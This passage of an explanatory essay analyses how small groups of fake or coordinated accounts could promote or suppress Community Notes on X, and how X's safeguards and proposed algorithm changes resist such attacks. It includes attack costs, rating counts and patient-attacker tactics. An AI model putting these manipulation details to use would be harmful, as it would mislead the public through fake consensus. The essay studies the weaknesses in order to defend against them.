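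They then took real notes less than two weeks old, whose status could still change, and estimated how many extra ratings would push each over the threshold. The table shows the share of notes that needed fewer than ten. The first column of results assumes attackers can reach only the positions achieved in the simulation, and the second assumes they can reach any position found among real raters.

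| Notes with a quality score below | Positions from −0.4 to 0.4 | Positions from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (rated "not helpful") | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all notes under the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure is that 10.7% of notes in the lower half could be pushed over the threshold, but this assumes more extreme positions than the simulated accounts reached. With the positions they did reach, the figure is 7.0%. Nearly all the vulnerable notes in the lower half score between the lowest quarter and the median. The table implies that about a fifth of the notes in that range could be pushed over the threshold, compared with 1% of those in the lowest quarter.

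Small groups are therefore much more dangerous when a note is mediocre or disputed, as a plausible falsehood may be, than when most people have rejected it. No note that raters had already scored as not helpful could be rescued with fewer than ten ratings.

These figures apply only to the core formula, with no other safeguards and no response from honest raters. Chuai and colleagues found that displaying a note attracts more ratings, and honest raters may use these to get a bad note taken down. The surge of ratings that makes good notes unstable is therefore also a defence against fake agreement, but it may come too late because posts spread so quickly.

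Selvam and colleagues estimate that manipulating one note costs about $30.50. Ten accounts with eligible phone numbers cost $3 each per month, and the time to cast ten votes costs about 50 cents. The estimate is rough, partly because it counts only one month of phone service, although accounts must be six months old to rate. By this estimate, accounts make up nearly all of the cost. An attacker who used the same ten accounts on 20 notes in a month would pay about $2 per note, so a defence has to make accounts either more expensive or harder to reuse.

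### When a hostile rating raises the score

Selvam and colleagues also found a failure of monotonicity in X's formula, because calling a note "not helpful" can raise its quality score.

Fitting a note's score is like drawing a straight line on a chart. Each rater is a point, with political position on the horizontal axis and rating on the vertical axis. The slope of the line is the note's position, and its height at the political centre is the note's quality.

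Suppose several raters at −0.5 all call a note helpful, so their points coincide at a height of 1. A new rater at −1 then calls it not helpful, adding a point at a height of 0. The line through the two points rises by 1 every half unit, so its height at the centre, which is the note's quality, is 2. If the new rater had called the note helpful, the line would have been flat and the quality would have been 1, half what it is with the hostile rating.

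X's penalties make the effect much smaller but don't remove it. If 30 typical raters at −0.5 all approve a note, the penalised formula gives it a quality score of about 0.26. Another approval from a rater at −1 raises the score to 0.27, while a rejection from the same rater raises it to 0.30. This happens because the formula initially attributes much of the 30 approvals to shared politics. When someone further out on the same side rejects the note, shared politics explains those approvals less well, so the formula attributes more of them to quality.

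The failure occurs only in the unusual case where the existing raters are tightly clustered on one side and the new rater is more extreme than they are. It is probably more of a problem for honest raters, who may unknowingly help a note they dislike, than an opportunity for attackers.

Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, describes a second failure, in which a favourable rating lowers the score. X multiplies its penalties by the average number of ratings per note, about 60. This has roughly the same effect as giving every new note nine imaginary ratings of zero. If $k$ people rate a note and $e_j$ is the part of rating $j$ that leniency and politics don't explain, the score is

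$$q = \frac{\sum_j e_j}{k + 9}.$$

The imaginary ratings make X much more cautious about new notes. With the scaling, nine approving raters at the political centre give a note a score of about 0.42, which is barely enough to pass, instead of 0.82.

A note with 20 ratings whose unexplained parts add up to 11.6 has a score of 11.6/29 = 0.40, just enough to qualify. If a rater who calls almost everything helpful also calls this note helpful, the formula accounts for that rater's leniency, so the rating adds only 0.1 to the numerator but 1 to the denominator. The score falls to 11.7/30 = 0.39, and the note no longer qualifies. X reduces this problem by sometimes letting a displayed note stay up until its score falls below 0.39.

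### Detecting raters who act together

X looks for accounts whose ratings are more similar than chance would explain. It can discard their ratings, or recalculate scores without them and see which notes change the most. A group that uses the same accounts on many notes becomes easier to detect with each one, so this defence reduces the advantage of reusing accounts.

A later extension of this system also looks for coordination between note writers and raters. According to Social Media Today, it treats coordinated ratings as if they all came from one user. In the example with five right-wing raters, the system would count the five hostile accounts as one. The right's approval would fall only from 80% to 67%, and the note would keep a score of 0.51 and stay up.

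Coordinated campaigns are hard to detect because honest people with similar interests also rate the same notes in the same way. Five people who follow Sunak and dislike his critics could produce a pattern much like the British group's. A strict detector would silence some of these honest raters, and loosening it to avoid that would let real campaigns through. Identical text and bursts of activity help distinguish campaigns from honest agreement. An appeal to thousands of Telegram users would be harder to detect because each person might act only once, leaving no history of coordination.

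X also recalculates each note's quality score without the platform's most active 0.1% of raters, around 1,500 of the roughly 1.5 million in the data. If the score falls too far, the note needs more ratings before it can appear. This prevents a few very active raters from deciding what everyone sees, and catches attackers who rate so much that they join this group. But the group also includes some of the most dedicated volunteers, so good notes that depend on them will take longer to appear.

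A third safeguard does little against fake agreement. X requires at least four more "helpful" than "not helpful" ratings from raters on each side of the political divide, and sometimes more. Attackers whose accounts already pose as raters from both sides can meet this requirement, so Selvam and colleagues expect it to add only a few ratings to the number an attack needs.

### Why random invitations make attacks expensive

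Contributors can normally rate any note they like, so an attacker with ten fake accounts can give a note ten ratings. If X chose the raters at random, most of those accounts would never get to rate the targeted note.

If X invited 1% of eligible accounts to rate a note, an attacker who needed ten ratings would have to control about 1,000 accounts to expect ten invitations. At $3 each, those accounts would cost $3,000, compared with $30 for ten accounts. The attacker would still have only a slightly better than even chance of receiving at least ten invitations. With just ten accounts, the chance of all ten being invited would be one in 100 million trillion.

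Stricter identity checks would exclude some honest people, whereas random invitations make each account less useful without excluding anyone.

X has too few ratings to ignore uninvited ones, so it lets people rate freely but recalculates each note's quality using only ratings it solicited, for instance through notifications. X withholds the note if the result differs too much from the score based on all ratings. Selvam and colleagues call this population sample filtering, and X deployed it before they published their paper.

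The method is sensible, but how well it prevents manipulation depends on how X invites people to rate. Attackers can't easily exploit requests sent to random accounts, but a page of notes that need help, which contributors can open whenever they like, would give persistent attackers more chances to rate. Accounts that answer every request also have more influence than those that usually ignore requests, so fake accounts could make up a larger share of the solicited ratings than of all accounts.

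Small samples also make the filter imprecise. If 60% of people find a note helpful, the share among 20 solicited raters has a standard error of 11 percentage points, compared with about 5 points for 100 raters. A filter that reacted to small differences would block many good notes by chance, so X has to tolerate differences large enough to hide some manipulation. Waiting for more solicited ratings would make the filter more precise but delay the note.

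Selvam and colleagues argue for the filter because it makes attacks harder, but they don't measure how many attacks it stops. Laprevotte provides some indirect evidence that most published notes did not result from fake agreement. X asked randomly chosen contributors to rate notes, and 91% of their ratings of published notes were "helpful", excluding answers between "helpful" and "not helpful". This evidence is partly circular if X's filter had already withheld notes that these contributors disliked.

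### Protection against suppression

Most of these safeguards do more to keep bad notes hidden than to get good notes shown. X withholds a note if solicited raters disagree with everyone else, but Selvam and colleagues describe no rule that restores a note when solicited raters like it and everyone else does not. The check on the most active raters and the minimum number of helpful ratings can only delay a note or keep it hidden. In its announcement about coordinated ratings, X similarly promised to stop them from helping notes reach helpful status.

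The British group and the Telegram users were trying to remove notes, so most of these safeguards would not have stopped them. Discarding coordinated ratings could protect a good note, but only if X discards hostile ratings as readily as favourable ones. X could also use solicited ratings in both directions, displaying a note that randomly chosen raters find helpful even when uninvited raters have voted it down. This would need a larger sample, because an error would show the public a bad note.

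Suppressing notes seems easier than promoting them in the core formula as well. In Laprevotte's tests, one established account could remove 24.4% of the published notes it targeted, while five accounts could get only 4.0% of pending notes published. Selvam and colleagues also found that a handful of ratings could push many displayed notes below the threshold. Laprevotte used a reconstruction of X's formula that matches X's decisions only moderately well, so the exact percentages may not apply to X.

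### Open data and speed

X publishes its algorithm and, after 48 hours, the ratings. Attackers can use this data to estimate how the algorithm models different raters and notes. Selvam and colleagues judge that this analysis takes almost no resources, and they see no way to change that meaningfully without making the system less transparent.

The same openness lets outsiders find weaknesses and propose repairs. Chuai and colleagues could measure how often notes disappear, and Selvam and colleagues could test the formula on real notes. Attackers could still find and exploit a secret system's weaknesses by trial and error, but independent researchers would find it much harder to warn the public. Keeping the data open seems worthwhile, especially since random invitations protect a note even if attackers know exactly how the formula works.

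The speed of publication is harder to protect. X could force attackers to use more accounts by raising the threshold for publication or requiring more ratings, but either change would delay honest notes, which already tend to arrive too late. Puzzles that block automated voting have a similar drawback, because they discourage volunteers. They would also give the platform little protection, since voting by hand costs an attacker only about five cents per rating.

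Adding political dimensions might make agreement harder to fake, but the extra dimensions could represent something irrelevant. Selvam and colleagues warn that the algorithm might learn to look for agreement between people who like different writing styles or senses of humour.

### Giving more weight to informative raters

A different approach is to make the formula learn whose ratings are worth most. The standard model corrects for each rater's leniency and politics, then lets everyone count equally towards a note's quality. Goyal and colleagues add one number per rater in a method called quality-sensitive matrix factorisation:

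$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + l_u + s_u\,q_n + f_u\,g_n.$$

The new number, $s_u$, measures how strongly rater $u$ responds to a note's quality. The other terms are the same as in the standard model, and the two models are identical if $s_u$ is 1 for every rater. A rater who votes only according to politics, or who calls everything helpful, should get a much lower value.

Suppose that, after correcting for leniency and politics, four honest raters give a note 0.3 each and an attacker gives it −0.5. The ordinary average is 0.14. If the attacker's sensitivity is 0.48 and the others' is 1, the new estimate, leaving out the penalties, is

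$$\frac{4 \times 0.3 - 0.48 \times 0.5}{4 + 0.48^2} \approx 0.23.$$

This is much closer to the honest raters' 0.3, though the attacker still has some effect.

Goyal and colleagues fitted the model to 45 million ratings of 365,431 notes from the six months before the 2024 US election. Most raters had weights close to the standard weight, but the lowest 1% had weights of 0.48 or less, and the highest 1% had at least 1.45. The differences seem to be real, because estimates from two random halves of the same person's ratings had a correlation of 0.89 among people with at least 500 ratings. The correlation was only 0.33 for people with 20 to 50 ratings, so the method gives little information about most newcomers.

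The method's main benefit is speed, because it needs fewer ratings. It needed about 27% fewer where the standard model used 20 ratings and 40% fewer where the standard model used 160. This would ease the conflict between speed and security. However, Goyal and colleagues tested the method only on notes that eventually received at least 200 ratings. They also compared each model's early estimates with its own later ones, so a model that quickly settled on the wrong answer would also do well.

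They also generated artificial ratings of notes whose true quality they knew. The new model's error was 37% lower than the standard model's when half the raters ignored quality, but only 6% lower when every rater responded to it.

### Tests against coordinated attackers

Goyal and colleagues first corrupted the ratings of up to 100,000 active raters. A third voted by ideology, a third at random, and a third called everything helpful. Their average weight fell to between 0.48 and 0.62, while that of honest raters stayed at 1 or slightly above. The method can therefore detect people who rate badly all the time, but a campaign is more likely to rate badly only on the items it wants to influence.

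In a second, more realistic test, Goyal and colleagues formed 100 groups of real raters, each drawn from one political side, and had every member reject the same highly rated notes from the other side. All the attackers had made at least 50 ratings, so their starting weights were based on real histories. The table shows how far the targeted notes' quality scores typically moved, in standard deviations. These figures are the square roots of the average squared movements that Goyal and colleagues report.

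| Raters per group | Standard model | Quality-sensitive model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 4% |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 16% |
| 40 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 22% |
| 80 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 17% |

Measured by squared movement, as in the paper, the reductions are 8%, 29%, 39% and 31%. By either measure, the method helped least against the smallest groups, the ones most similar to the group in Britain. Goyal and colleagues did not report how many of the notes would no longer have appeared on X. The notes all had at least 200 ratings before the attack, so notes with fewer ratings would probably have moved further.

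### Patient attackers

Someone could also rate honestly for months, build up a high weight, and then give false ratings to a few important notes. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

Suppose an account has rated 200 notes, each with a quality of either 0.3 or −0.3, and every rating matched the note's quality perfectly after correcting for leniency and politics, so its weight is 1. It then rates five notes with a quality of 0.5 as if their quality were −0.5. With the penalty Goyal and colleagues used, its weight falls only to about 0.88, because the weight depends on the account's whole history. The influence limiter has the same weakness.

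Building such a history takes work, and the account supplies useful ratings in the meantime. A group that wants to influence one election may still find this worthwhile. A large group could do more damage by shifting the estimated quality of many notes, because the model would then give raters higher scores for agreeing with the attackers.

Attackers can use new accounts more easily than accounts they have built up patiently. The model gives every account a starting weight of 1 and reduces it only when the account's ratings prove uninformative, so a disposable account has normal influence from the beginning. Goyal and colleagues suggest that a platform could instead start newcomers at zero and make them earn influence. This would resist fake accounts better, but it would slow the scoring of new notes and might discourage volunteers whose first ratings did not count.

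They also suggest giving recent ratings more weight than old ones. An account that turned hostile would lose influence faster, and someone who had rated carelessly in the past could recover. This works less well against accounts that lie only occasionally. If five of an account's last 100 ratings are false, even a model that uses only those 100 will score the account as mostly reliable.

### Publishing by precedent

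Laprevotte proposes a rule that would protect notes from suppression without replacing X's formula. The rule compares a new note's ratings with those that earlier notes had when X published them. It uses eight measures, four for each political side: the strength of support, the strength of opposition, the number of raters and the number of strongly partisan raters.

To qualify, a note must have ratings at least as good as those of five published notes on all eight measures. It must also have enough total support, and no rejected note may have ratings at least as good as its own on every measure. Finally, the note must still qualify after one imaginary rating, as hostile as the rule allows, is added on either side. This last test removed 53% of the notes that reached it.

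Under this rule, an extra favourable rating can never make a note lose its place if the raters' estimated leniency and positions, and the list of earlier notes, stay fixed. Of 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026, the rule would have published 35,945 that X did not. Solicited raters found these helpful 85.8% of the time, compared with 86.5% for notes that only X published. For notes that both would have published, the rule was faster by a median of 0.9 hours.

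Laprevotte would use the rule alongside X's formula, so that a note appears if either one accepts it. Attackers would then find it harder to remove a published note, because both would have to reject it, but easier to get a bad note published, because only one would have to accept it.

| Attack | X's core formula | With the added rule |
|---|---|---|
| One account tries to suppress a published note | 24.4% succeed | 5.6% succeed |
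| Five accounts try to publish a pending note | 4.0% succeed | 17.7% succeed |

The trade-off might be worthwhile for posts where a missing correction does more harm than a poor one, provided X's other safeguards stop most fake agreement. Laprevotte also tested a stricter version that allows for a note losing some of its support. It narrowed the gap between the two kinds of attack, but published fewer notes and took longer to publish them.
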